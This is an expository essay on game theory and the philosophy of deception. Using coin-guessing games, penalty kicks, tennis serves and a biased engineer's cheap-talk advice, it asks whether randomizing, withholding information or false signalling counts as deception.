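# Randomizing, withholding and false signalling in games of hidden information: which of them is deception?

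## Hidden information, strategies and beliefs, and what deception usually means

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In many such situations, from card games to wars, at least one player has private information, which is something that player knows and another does not. Players in these games do three things that are easy to confuse: they randomize so that nobody can predict them, they withhold what they know, and they send false signals. A signal is anything one player observes another do, and it is false if it makes something untrue look more likely than it did before.

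In a children's guessing game, Ruth hides a coin in one hand behind her back, then holds out both fists. Leo picks one and keeps the coin if he finds it. Ruth can randomize by tossing a second coin to decide which hand to use, so that no habit of hers helps him. She can withhold information by holding both fists level and keeping quiet. Or she can signal falsely by squeezing the empty fist until the knuckles whiten, as if it held the coin. In each case, Ruth wants Leo to lose, he may well do so, and something she did helps bring that about. These shared features can make all three look like deception.

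Leo's beliefs differ, though. After the coin toss or the silence, he gives each hand a probability of one half and knows that he is guessing. After the squeeze, he leans towards the empty hand, but only if he takes a squeeze as a sign of the coin. If he works out that Ruth squeezes the empty fist, he will pick the other one, and if Ruth expects that, she will squeeze differently. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This second-guessing stops there, because everyone already understands how everyone else plays. Can such play still be deception, and if so, by whose definition?

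### Unseen moves and unknown types

Without the squeeze, the guessing game has two moves. Ruth puts the coin in her left or right hand, then Leo picks a hand, so play can end in four ways, and Leo wins in two of them. Suppose first that Ruth plays with open palms. On his turn, Leo is in one of two positions, coin on the left or coin on the right, and he can see which. He has four complete plans: always pick left, always pick right, pick the hand with the coin, or pick the hand without it. Picking the hand with the coin wins every time.

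When Ruth closes her fists, the moves and payoffs stay the same, but Leo can no longer tell the two positions apart. Game theorists call positions that the player to move cannot tell apart an information set. A plan has to prescribe one action for the whole set, because Leo cannot act on a difference he cannot see. He can therefore no longer use the plan "pick the hand with the coin" or the plan "pick the empty hand". He can still always pick left or always pick right, and each of these plans wins half the time if Ruth hides the coin at random.

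In chess every information set holds exactly one position. Two players who move at the same instant are in Leo's situation, since neither has seen the other's move. Information sets depend on what each player has seen, not on when the moves are made.

A game with unseen moves is a game of imperfect information. Leo might also not know something other than a move. Suppose Ruth is his aunt, and he does not know whether she wants to keep the coin or wants him to have it. This is a game of incomplete information, because Leo does not know Ruth's type, meaning her aims, options and knowledge. It seems harder to analyze, because a player who is unsure of another's aims also has to consider what the other believes about his uncertainty, and so on without end.

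The economist John Harsanyi got around this in 1967 and 1968 by adding a move at the start of the game. Chance draws Ruth's type, say friendly with probability 2/3 and competitive with probability 1/3, and Ruth sees the draw but Leo does not. Leo's ignorance of her character is now ignorance of an unseen move, so the usual methods apply. When he faces the two fists, his information set contains four positions, one for each combination of type and hiding place. The method requires both players to agree on the odds of the opening draw, and real people may not.

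A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every information set the player might reach. A pure strategy involves no chance. If Ruth hides the coin and squeezes a fist, "hide left, squeeze right" is one of her four possible combinations. A mixed strategy, in the strict sense, is a random choice among whole plans. Ruth writes the combinations on slips of paper, draws one before the game and follows it. With a behaviour strategy, she instead randomizes at each information set as she reaches it, perhaps tossing one coin to choose the hiding place and another to choose the fist.

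Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behaviour strategies are equivalent in any finite game whose players never forget what they knew or did. For every strategy of either kind, there is one of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do. It therefore makes no difference whether Ruth randomizes once beforehand or step by step, and "mixed strategy" can refer to both.

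### What the receiver should believe

Much of the formal work on deception uses a simple game with a sender and a receiver. Chance determines the state of the world. The sender sees the state and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal, then acts. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the act. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, trace the game to the philosopher David Lewis, who studied the case where both players want the same thing; Brian Skyrms later studied cases where the players' interests conflict.

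Before the signal, the receiver holds prior probabilities, one for each state. After it he holds posterior ones, and Bayes' rule connects the two. In the notation that Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses, P(θ) is the prior probability of state θ, σ(m | θ) is the probability that a sender who has seen θ sends signal m, and μ(θ | m) is the receiver's posterior:

μ(θ | m) = σ(m | θ) P(θ) / P(m)

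Here P(m) is the overall probability of the signal, which is σ(m | θ) P(θ) summed over all states. The formula includes σ, so a receiver cannot interpret a signal, such as a squeezed fist, without some view of the sender's strategy.

In the two-type version of the guessing game, Ruth hides the coin at random. If she is friendly, she squeezes the fist that holds it, and if she is competitive, she squeezes the empty one. Over 90 rounds, we would expect her to be friendly in 60 and competitive in 30, and to squeeze her left fist in 45. In 30 of those 45 rounds, she is friendly and the coin is on the left. In the other 15, she is competitive and the coin is on the right. So after a left squeeze, Leo's posterior probability that the coin is in the left hand is 30/45, or 2/3.

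These strategies form an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. For games like this one, Sobel requires that the sender's strategy be a best response to the receiver's, that the receiver's be a best response to his own beliefs, and that those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule whenever possible. (It isn't possible for a signal that nobody ever sends, because the signal has probability zero and the formula would divide by it. Beliefs after such a signal are to some extent free, and some equilibria depend on that freedom.) Leo does best to pick the squeezed fist, which wins two rounds in three. Given that he does so, a friendly Ruth wants to squeeze the fist with the coin and a competitive Ruth wants to squeeze the empty one, as they already do.

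The competitive Ruth fools Leo in every round she plays, even though he knows her strategy, because he doesn't know which Ruth he is facing. If fewer than half of the aunts were friendly, Leo would pick the unsqueezed fist, the competitive Ruth would want to squeeze the coin instead, and their strategies would no longer be in equilibrium. With no friendly aunts, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In equilibrium, a squeeze then gives Leo no help, because if it did, Ruth would do better to squeeze at random.

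Fallis and Lewis use a richer example, a game of Skyrms's that they illustrate with a story about mating animals. Females of an imaginary species are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, with equal probability, and a male chooses where to mate after getting a signal from the female. The first number in each pair is her payoff and the second is his.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
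|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Purely aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Without any signal, the male's best choice is the water, worth 6.7 to him on average. Now suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. The terrestrial and amphibious types are pooling, which means they send the same signal despite having different private information. The aquatic type is separating, which means it sends a signal no other type sends. After the shared signal, the male's posterior is one half each for terrestrial and amphibious. The beach is then worth 8 to him and either alternative 5, so he goes to the beach. Every female gets 10, the most she can get, and this too is an equilibrium.

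The same payoffs also support an equilibrium in which females randomize. A terrestrial female sends a first signal with probability 7/9 and a second with probability 2/9, an amphibious female does the reverse, and only aquatic females send a third signal. The male still prefers the beach after either of the first two signals, by a small margin (8 against about 7.8). No individual female has to randomize. As Fallis and Lewis point out, 7/9 of the terrestrial females could always send the first signal and the remaining 2/9 always the second, and the male would face the same odds.

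### Right on average, wrong in the single case

In all of these equilibria, the receiver's posteriors, weighted by how often he holds them, average to his prior. In the guessing game, Leo's probability for the left hand is 2/3 after a squeeze on the left and 1/3 after a squeeze on the right. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1/2, which was his prior. In the pooling equilibrium of the mating game, the receiver's probability for terrestrial is 1/2 after the shared signal, which arrives two thirds of the time, and 0 after the aquatic signal, which arrives one third of the time. The weighted average is 1/3, which is also the prior.

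The general proof takes one line. Multiply each posterior by the probability of the signal that leads to it, add up over all signals, and put in Bayes' rule:

Σ P(m) μ(θ | m) = Σ P(m) · σ(m | θ) P(θ) / P(m) = P(θ) · Σ σ(m | θ) = P(θ)

P(m) cancels. The last step holds because a sender in state θ always sends some signal, so her probabilities add up to one. The result holds whenever the receiver has the right prior and knows the sender's strategy. The sender need not be honest, well disposed or even playing well.

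So no sender can shift such a receiver's beliefs in the same direction with every signal. If some signals make him more hopeful, others must make him correspondingly less hopeful. His probabilities also match the actual frequencies. In the 45 rounds in which Leo gives the left hand a probability of 2/3, the coin is there 30 times. He still picks the wrong fist in the other 15, and in 30 of the full 90 rounds, even though he makes no mistake of reasoning in any of them.

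He even gains from looking at the squeezes, since he wins two thirds of the rounds by following them and would win only half if he ignored them. The average probability he gives to the hand that holds the coin also rises, from 1/2 to 5/9 (it is 2/3 in two rounds out of three and 1/3 in the other one). Sobel describes the same predicament in games where an informed sender with interests of her own advises a receiver. A rational receiver is not deceived "on average", yet in some states the sender's message leads him to a worse decision than another message would have. He knows this, but he could avoid it only by ignoring her altogether, which would leave him worse off overall.

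The guarantee does not hold if the receiver is wrong about the strategy. Suppose Leo believes his aunt is friendly nine times in ten, when the true figure is two in three. He will assign a probability of 0.9 to the coin being in the squeezed hand, but it will be there in only about 67 rounds out of 100, and averaging over more rounds will not remove the error.

We already know everything about the game, so whether to say that the competitive Ruth deceives Leo depends only on what we mean by "deceive."

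### What philosophers mean by deceiving

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon finds this too broad. It would mean that a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light, and that a speaker who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning David Lewis, deceives a listener who thinks of C. S. Lewis. The traditional remedy is to require intention, so that deceiving means intentionally causing a belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb: unlike lying, deceiving requires that the victim actually believe something false.

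Philosophers have since adjusted almost every part of this formula. Thomas Carson includes cases where the deceiver sustains a false belief that the victim already had. In one version, he also requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim is true. On that version, a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades someone that it is deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Mahon adds that the deceiver must bring about evidence and the victim must form the belief on the basis of that evidence. Under Mahon's condition, someone who writes a book so that a man will read it and come to believe falsely in vampires deceives him, but someone who causes the same belief by operating on his brain or handing him another author's book does not.

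None of these versions requires words. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. A squeezed fist has no accepted meaning, so Ruth isn't lying when she squeezes the empty one, but she may still be deceiving. Kant's example of deceiving without lying was a man who packs a bag so that others will think he is leaving on a journey. A person can also deceive by telling the truth, as when a traveller tells a distrustful acquaintance his real destination and expects the acquaintance to infer a different one.

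The main dispute is over whether deception requires intention. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, holds that it does and reports that the vast majority of thinkers agree. Dissenters, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that people can deceive by accident or by mistake. Fallis and Lewis note that an intention requirement also excludes most of what biologists want to study, because a firefly or a butterfly that misleads a predator doesn't intend to affect the predator's beliefs. Many biologists therefore require instead that the sender benefit from misleading the receiver, which still separates deception from accident.

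Intentionally causing a false belief may also not be enough for deception. *Deceiving versus manipulating* (Fallis, 2024) discusses cases in which, according to Cohen, someone intentionally causes a false belief but only manipulates the victim. Cohen therefore defines deception in terms of communication. This dispute matters little for Ruth and Leo, because a squeeze that she means him to notice is communication by most standards.

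Another important difficulty is that the traditional definition requires belief, and Leo, who puts the probability that the coin is in the squeezed fist at 2/3, does not exactly believe it is there. He thinks it is more likely to be there than in the other fist. If deception requires outright belief, a competitive Ruth never deceives anyone who knows the odds. Fallis and Lewis think this requirement is too strict, and they give the example of a big poker bet that does not convince an opponent but creates enough doubt for him to fold. They also cite several philosophers, including Chisholm and Feehan, who hold that shifting someone's probabilities can be enough for deception.

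That seems the better view for games, where players act on odds all the time. On that view, the competitive Ruth easily meets the traditional test for deception. She means to move Leo towards believing a falsehood, has every reason to expect that she will succeed, and does. Knowing her strategy does not help him, because he does not know her type. By contrast, the Ruth who merely tosses a coin to choose a hand wants Leo not to know, and if he guesses wrong, he does so without believing anything false.

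### Keeping someone in the dark

Not everyone accepts that last distinction. Chisholm and Feehan listed eight ways to deceive, and causing a false belief is only one of them. They distinguished positive deception, which leaves the victim with a false belief, from negative deception, which leaves the victim without a true one. A person can do either by acting (commission) or by letting it happen (omission). Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

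| The victim... | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| gains a false belief | packing a bag to suggest a journey | letting someone read a news story one knows to be false |
| keeps a false belief | giving a doubter new false evidence | not correcting a child's belief in Santa Claus |
| loses a true belief | distracting a forgetful person so that they forget | letting the distraction happen |
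| goes without a true belief | hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake | never mentioning the earthquake |

By the definition in the bottom row, Ruth deceives Leo just by closing her hands, and so does every card player who holds their cards facing inwards. Mahon and Carson disagree because they distinguish ignorance from error. Hiding the name of Estonia's capital from someone keeps them from knowing it, but doesn't make them believe that it is Riga. They call this keeping someone in the dark. Chisholm and Feehan themselves concede that Augustine and Aquinas did not use "deception" for hiding the truth.

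For games of hidden information, it is much more useful to define deception narrowly, so that withholding information doesn't count. If it did count, the rules of poker would require every player to deceive from the first deal, and the word would no longer single out anything a player does. Withholding can still be a wrong, and *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* treats it as one, using "making someone ignorant" to include keeping them as ignorant as they already were.

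Writers on war and conjuring have mostly counted hiding as deception. Bell and Whaley, in *Cheating*, define deception as the advantageous distortion of perceived reality and divide it into hiding the real and showing the false. Hiding comes in three forms. Masking blends a thing into its background, as when a Soviet submarine sailed to Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship. Repackaging gives it a different appearance, as with an armed ship disguised as a small freighter. Dazzling is used when the other side already knows about the thing. In 1944 General Patton's planners could not hide the Third Army's move from the Germans, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real.

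Showing has three forms too. Mimicking copies some feature of a real thing, as a duck call does. Inventing makes up something new, such as a rubber tank. Decoying draws attention elsewhere, as a bird does when she pretends to be injured to lead a predator away from her nest. Bell and Whaley add that all showing involves hiding, because displaying something false also conceals what is real, but hiding almost never involves showing.

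Their distinction is close to the one between withholding and false signalling, but not the same. They count the disguised warship as something hidden, but anyone who sees it receives evidence of a harmless freighter, which is a false signal. Patton's five armies look more like randomizing, because the Germans had several possibilities to consider and little reason to favour one over another. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) similarly pairs dissimulation, which is hiding or withholding information, with simulation, which is putting out wrong information. It counts both as deception, which it defines as manipulating appearances so that they convey a false reality. That definition fits withholding poorly, because a closed fist conveys nothing, true or false, about where the coin is.

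### Four tests

These disagreements reduce to four tests for deception that one can apply to a particular game once its strategies and probabilities are written out. The intention test is met when someone acts in order to cause a false belief and succeeds. The accuracy test, which goes back to Skyrms, is met when a signal benefits its sender and leaves the receiver's probabilities further from the truth than they were before the signal. Sobel's alternative-message test is met when another available signal would have left the receiver closer to the truth. The systematic-error test is met only when the receiver is wrong about how the sender behaves, and so is wrong on average.

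## The penalty kick: randomizing to stay unpredictable

The simplest game to put through these tests has no signal. Without the squeeze, Ruth and Leo's guessing game is matching pennies. In the usual version, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player with any habit loses money to an opponent who spots it, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability.

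A penalty kick in football is a game of matching pennies with uneven payoffs. The goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's choice of side and the kicker wants to avoid a match, and the payoffs are uneven because most kickers shoot better to one side. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, too fast for a keeper to see where it is going and then dive, so the two players in effect choose at the same moment.

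### Solving the kick

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, most of them in Italy, Spain and England. He sorted the shots by the kicker's natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. He counted the few shots down the centre as natural too, because professionals told him that they found the two equally easy. The kickers with the most penalties, and the keepers with the most, produced these scoring rates, in per cent:

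| | Keeper dives to weak side | Keeper dives to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to weak side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kicker shoots to natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

A kicker who always shot to his natural side would soon meet keepers who always dived there, and he would score 70 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that he shoots to his weak side with probability k. His chance of scoring then depends on the dive:

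Keeper dives to weak side: 58.30k + 92.91(1 − k)

Keeper dives to natural side: 94.97k + 69.92(1 − k)

A keeper who knows k will dive to whichever side gives the lower scoring rate, so the kicker does best when the two rates are equal. That gives 22.99 = 59.66k, or k = 0.385, and he scores 79.6 per cent of the time whichever way the keeper goes. He would do worse by tossing a fair coin, because at k = 0.5 the keeper would dive to the weak side every time and hold him to 75.6 per cent.

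A keeper sometimes dives to the kicker's weak side, where he thinks the shot is less likely to go, because a correct dive there does more to reduce the kicker's chance of scoring. It cuts that chance by about 37 percentage points, from 95 to 58 per cent, while a correct dive to the natural side cuts it by only 23. When 38.5 per cent of shots go to the weak side, the larger benefit of a correct dive there exactly offsets the lower chance of guessing correctly, so the keeper does equally well diving either way.

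By the same argument, the keeper has to dive to the weak side with probability 0.420, and the kicker then also scores 79.6 per cent of the time whichever side he chooses. The two mixtures form an equilibrium. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a solution of this kind, in which each player's mixture secures a certain average result whatever the other does. Economists therefore often call such play "minimax".

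The players came close to the predicted rates. Kickers chose the weak side 40.0 per cent of the time, against a predicted 38.5, and keepers dived there 42.3 per cent of the time, against a predicted 42.0.

### Do professionals really mix?

Averages like these could hide predictable players. If four kickers in ten always shot to the weak side and the rest never did, the average would look right, but a keeper who kept records could predict where each of them would shoot. Palacios-Huerta therefore tested 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers individually, each with at least 30 penalties.

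If keepers mix correctly, each kicker should score equally often on both sides. A kicker's success rates are thus mainly a test of the keepers he faces, and a keeper's are mainly a test of the kickers. Palacios-Huerta could reject equality at the 5 per cent level for three of the 42 players, when chance alone would produce about two. The test is weak for any one player. Catanha, who played for Celta, scored on 74 per cent of his shots to one side and 90 per cent to the other, but with only 39 kicks the difference was not significant. The joint tests are more convincing. In simulations where keepers dived each way half the time, the joint test on the kickers detected it 70 per cent of the time.

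Equilibrium also requires serial independence, meaning that a player's past choices don't help predict the next one. In experiments, people asked to produce a random sequence usually switch too often, because long repeats don't look random to them. Palacios-Huerta counted each player's runs, or unbroken stretches of choices to the same side, and found too many or too few for only two of the 42 players, which is again what chance would produce. The result also held in shoot-outs, where the kicks follow one another quickly.

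Tuyls, Omidshafiei and Muller, with colleagues, repeated the exercise on 12,399 penalties from 2011 to 2017. The fit was still good, though a little looser: kickers chose the weak side 47.5 per cent of the time, against a predicted 43.1. It was worse when they treated the centre as a separate choice. In their preprint, *Game Plan* (2020), the equilibrium sends 12 per cent of shots down the middle, but kickers sent only 6 per cent there. Its scoring rates and the keepers' actual dives imply that a central shot would succeed about 89 per cent of the time, against 82 or 83 per cent for the sides. These figures are rough because they pool left-footed and right-footed kickers, but they suggest that professionals are passing up goals. Perhaps kickers worry about how they would look if the keeper stood still and caught the ball.

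Tennis offers far more data. The server picks a direction and the receiver has to guess, much as a goalkeeper does. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders studied about 3,000 serves from ten long men's matches. Servers won about equally often in both directions, but they changed direction too often for their choices to be random. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, then used nearly 500,000 serves from a ball-tracking system. Men's win rates in the two directions were still statistically equal. Women's fitted the prediction of equal rates less well, because of matches in which the receiver ranked below the median. Both men's and women's serve directions were serially correlated, though less so among higher-ranked men.

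Two other studies reach a less flattering conclusion. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, add a third serve direction, straight at the receiver's body, and analyze whole service games rather than single points. They reject equal win rates for most of the elite servers they examine. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his share of service games won against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent just by choosing directions better. This estimate assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and Anderson and colleagues advise against the strategy because a receiver would eventually learn it. Tennis scoring also magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins 62 per cent of games instead of 50.

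*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) finds that most of the ten top male servers it studied saved their better serves for points on which they risked losing the game. When it pools those points with the rest, the study largely reproduces the earlier failure to reject equilibrium. In one of its examples, the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe served down the middle on about half of his points from the left side of the court, but on only 20 per cent of those at 30–40. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Björn Borg was moving over to cover the wide serve before McEnroe had hit it. McEnroe's serves looked unpredictable overall, but Borg could use the score to anticipate them. Still, holding back a good serve isn't necessarily a mistake, because receivers may get better at returning it the more they see it.

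### The same players in the laboratory

Laboratory subjects had been failing these tests for decades. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish professional footballers played almost perfect minimax with cards. That would mean mixing is a general skill, which players can learn on the pitch and use elsewhere.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, could not reproduce the result. They recruited students, professional bridge players, poker players at the World Series of Poker and 32 footballers, nearly all professionals, at three American clubs. In one game the correct strategy was to play a red card two thirds of the time. Students played it 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent, and more than half of the individuals in each group strayed further from the correct rate than chance would explain. The footballers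 played a game with four cards, in which the correct proportions were 40:20:20:20. As a group they came fairly close, but 63 per cent of those in one of the two roles missed these proportions by more than ten percentage points.

Players may depart from minimax because it is not the best reply to an opponent who plays badly. To test this, Levitt and colleagues also had poker players face a computer that started with the correct odds and exploited any departure from them, and they told the players what it would do. The players did no better. Another possible explanation is that the footballers did not connect the card game with penalties. None of the twelve who were asked whether it reminded them of any other game mentioned penalties.

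The Americans played 75 rounds in each role, against teammates in a locker room, whereas the Spaniards played 200 rounds in one role. Levitt and colleagues accept that any of these differences might matter. But Wooders reanalysed the Spanish data in 2010 and argued that they don't fit minimax either. Players who had used a card too often in the first half of the session tended to use it too seldom in the second. This keeps the totals close to the ideal, but it also makes the next card easier to predict. The totals were suspiciously good, since Levitt and colleagues calculated that players drawing at random with the right odds would come that close only one time in ten. On balance, the evidence suggests that people learn to randomize for a particular task and do not easily carry the skill over to another.

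### A mixed strategy without a coin

Hardly any footballer consults a random device before taking a penalty. A further difficulty for the theory is that in equilibrium the kicker scores 79.6 per cent of the time from either side, so he has no reason of his own to choose the weak side with probability 0.385 rather than 0.2 or 0.9.

In 1973 Harsanyi proposed an answer that economists call purification. A player's real payoffs vary slightly from day to day in ways that only he knows. Suppose the kicker's chance of scoring on his weak side changes by anything from minus one to plus one percentage point, with all values equally likely, and only he knows the change. The keeper's payoff from diving to that side has a similar private change, independent of the kicker's. Neither player randomizes. With the scoring rates above, the kicker does best to shoot to his weak side whenever his change is above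 0.23 points, and the keeper does best to dive there whenever his is above 0.15.

Under these two plans, 38.3 per cent of shots and 42.4 per cent of dives go to the weak side over many days, almost exactly the frequencies of the mixed equilibrium (38.5 and 42.0). The gap disappears as the feelings get smaller. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such plans. Each player nearly always has a definite reason for his choice, but his opponent knows only the odds. This explanation assumes that people respond to very small differences in their prospects, and that each knows how the other's feelings are distributed.

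In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger interpreted the mixture differently, as a description of what the keeper believes about the kicker rather than of the kicker himself. The kicker may have settled on a side the night before, and "38.5 per cent" is the probability that the keeper gives to the weak side.

To see why it is that probability and not another, suppose the keeper thought the two sides equally likely. He would dive to the weak side, where a correct dive is worth more. If the kicker knew what the keeper believed, and knew him to be rational, he would expect that dive and shoot to his natural side for certain. But if the keeper knew that the kicker was rational and expected that dive, he could no longer think the two sides equally likely. Aumann and Brandenburger proved more generally that if each of two players knows the payoffs, the other's rationality and the other's beliefs,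 those beliefs form an equilibrium.

This reading helps explain why 44 per cent of the footballers Levitt and colleagues questioned said they always do the same thing on penalties. Very few of them ever take one in a match, and a keeper who doesn't know a player's habit is as uncertain as if the player had tossed a coin. Opponents would exploit the same habit in a regular taker, because professionals keep written records of each other's penalties. In both cases, the player needs to limit what the opponent can predict, and tossing a coin is only one way to do that.

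### Is the goalkeeper deceived?

In equilibrium the keeper dives the wrong way on about 48 kicks in 100, which helps the kicker each time. Yet the keeper need not have believed anything false. He gave the weak side a probability of 0.385, which is how often shots go there. His dive also doesn't show that he believes the ball will go that way, because he often dives to the side he thinks less likely.

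The kicker does not deceive by any of the four tests. Like Ruth when she tosses a coin, he only wants the other player not to know, so he does not meet the intention test. He sends no signal, so the keeper's probabilities don't change and the accuracy test has nothing to measure. He also had no other signal that would have brought the keeper closer to the truth, since the keeper would have no reason to believe him if he announced his side. And the keeper is right about how kickers behave, so there is no systematic error. If the kicker chooses on a last-moment impulse, there is no fact to hide until he acts. If he decided the night before, or has one of Harsanyi's private feelings, he has private information but is only withholding it.

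Withholding can take some effort, because a player's movements can reveal his plan. Pete Sampras pooled his serves by tossing the ball to the same spot wherever he meant to serve, so that receivers could not read the toss. Palacios-Huerta wondered whether some penalty takers are readable, because the choices of eight of his 42 players were related to their opponent's choice on the same kick. But he used a lenient 20 per cent significance level, at which chance alone would produce about eight.

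Now suppose the kicker looks to his left and shoots to his right. The look is a signal about his intention. Imagine that seven kickers in ten can't help looking where they are about to shoot, and the other three deliberately look the other way. For a right-footed kicker, take the left as the natural side and the right as the weak side. At the equilibrium frequencies, about 385 of 1,000 kicks go right and 615 go left. The kicker looks left before 431 of the shots to the left and 115 of the shots to the right. After a look to the left, the keeper should put the probability of a shot to the right at 115/546, or 21 per cent, down from 38.5 per cent.

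The keeper will therefore dive to the kicker's left, and the kicker who shoots right will score 95 per cent of the time instead of 80. This kicker easily meets the intention test for deception, at least if a shift in probabilities counts as a false belief. He also meets the accuracy test, because the look benefits him and moves the keeper's beliefs away from the truth. He meets the alternative-message test because a look to the right would have raised the keeper's probability for that side to 59 per cent.

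The conclusion is different under the systematic-error test. After a look to the left, the ball goes right 21 per cent of the time, and a keeper who knows that three kickers in ten are faking estimates this correctly. He is deceived only if he gets the proportion of fakers wrong, for instance by assuming that all kickers look where they shoot. But if all kickers could control their eyes, keepers would end up learning nothing from looks, just as Leo learns nothing from squeezes when every aunt is competitive.

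An intention also differs from a hidden coin in that its owner can change it. A kicker who looks left after choosing to shoot right is misrepresenting his current intention. Another kicker may look left while still undecided, see the keeper lean that way, and only then choose the right. The keeper gets the same misleading evidence in both cases, but the second kicker had not yet settled on an intention that his look could misrepresent.

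## The biased adviser: false statements that fool nobody

Unlike a kicker's glance, words have accepted meanings, so an adviser can lie with them. The listener often knows that the adviser has a reason to lie. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a listener can learn from cheap talk, messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can check.

Suppose a town council must decide how much to spend on a bridge, and only its engineer knows how much the bridge needs. Every amount from 0 to 1 (in millions of pounds) is equally likely. The council wants to spend exactly what the bridge needs, while the engineer always wants to spend 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what the council spends and what that side wants it to spend.

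### What the engineer can credibly say

If the council believed exact figures, an engineer whose bridge needs 0.5 would ask for 0.6. A council that expected this would subtract 0.1, so she would ask for 0.7, and so on. No exact figure stays credible, but a vague statement can, because it doesn't let her exaggerate by just a little. She can only claim the next broad category, which may raise spending by far more than she wants.

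Let her say only whether the need is below or above some cut-off a. The council then spends the average of the amounts that remain possible, which is a/2 after "below" and (1 + a)/2 after "above". For the statements to be credible, an engineer whose bridge needs exactly a must not care which one she makes. She wants to spend a + 0.1, so this amount has to lie halfway between the council's two responses:

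a + 0.1 = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2]

This gives a = 0.3, and the council spends 0.15 or 0.65. At a need of 0.3 the engineer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. She prefers 0.15 when the need is smaller and 0.65 when it is larger, so she always tells the truth.

She can't credibly be more precise. The same halfway condition makes each category wider than the one below it by four times her bias, here 0.4, and three categories would need a scale at least 1.2 long. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two categories won't fit, and the council learns nothing. (It may learn nothing with a small bias too. If the council ignores the engineer, she has no reason to choose her words with care, and if she doesn't, it is right to ignore her.)

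The advice still helps the council, whose average squared error falls from 0.083 without it to 0.031 with it. Both sides would prefer complete honesty, though. The engineer's average loss is 0.041, and it would be 0.010 if the council always knew the true need. But complete honesty can't last, because once the council trusted her figures she would inflate them.

If a bridge needs 0.35, the engineer truthfully says "above 0.3" and the council spends 0.65, which is 0.30 too much. If she had falsely said "below 0.3", it would have spent 0.15, which is only 0.20 too little. The council would do better with the false message whenever the need is between 0.3 and 0.4.

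### Lies, deception and damage

Sobel defines a lie by what the words mean, regardless of the speaker's purpose or the listener's reaction. A message whose accepted meaning is "the state is in the set A" is a lie in state θ if θ is not in A, true if θ is in A, and the whole truth if A contains only θ. Ordinary usage partly supports this definition. The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

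Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe. A message m is deceptive in state θ if another available message n leaves θ possible, and the beliefs after m are a diluted version of the beliefs after n:

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is some set of probabilities that gives the true state no chance at all. A message is strongly deceptive if the listener could get from m's beliefs to the different beliefs after n just by moving towards certainty of the truth:

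μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

where I(· | θ) puts all the probability on θ. With only two states the definitions coincide, but with three they can differ. Suppose a surveyor knows that a cellar is dry and can send a buyer one of three messages, which would leave the buyer with these probabilities:

| | Dry | Damp | Flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Message B | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
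| Message C | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Message B is deceptive because its probabilities are half of A's plus half of a certainty that the cellar is damp. It isn't strongly deceptive, because B makes damp five times as likely as flooded while A makes them equally likely, and moving towards "dry" wouldn't change B's ratio. Message C is strongly deceptive because two thirds of C plus one third of a certainty that the cellar is dry gives A.

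The difference matters to a buyer who fears only flooding and will buy if the chance of it is below one in five. After message B he buys and ends up with a dry cellar, while the more accurate message A would have put him off. Message C can't help anyone in this way. Sobel proves that if a strongly deceptive message changes what a listener does, it leaves him worse off, whatever he wants, as long as he acts sensibly on his beliefs. Plain deception is certain to do this only to listeners who gain nothing unless they match the true state exactly.

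Damage, in Sobel's terms, is about results. If y(m) is what the listener does after message m, then m is damaging in state θ when some other message n would have served him better:

U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n))

The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on deceptive practices nearly combine the last two ideas. To count as deceptive, a practice must both mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and have a material effect on them. Sobel's definition of deception doesn't require such an effect, so a doctor who hides a painful diagnosis may deceive a patient and also benefit them.

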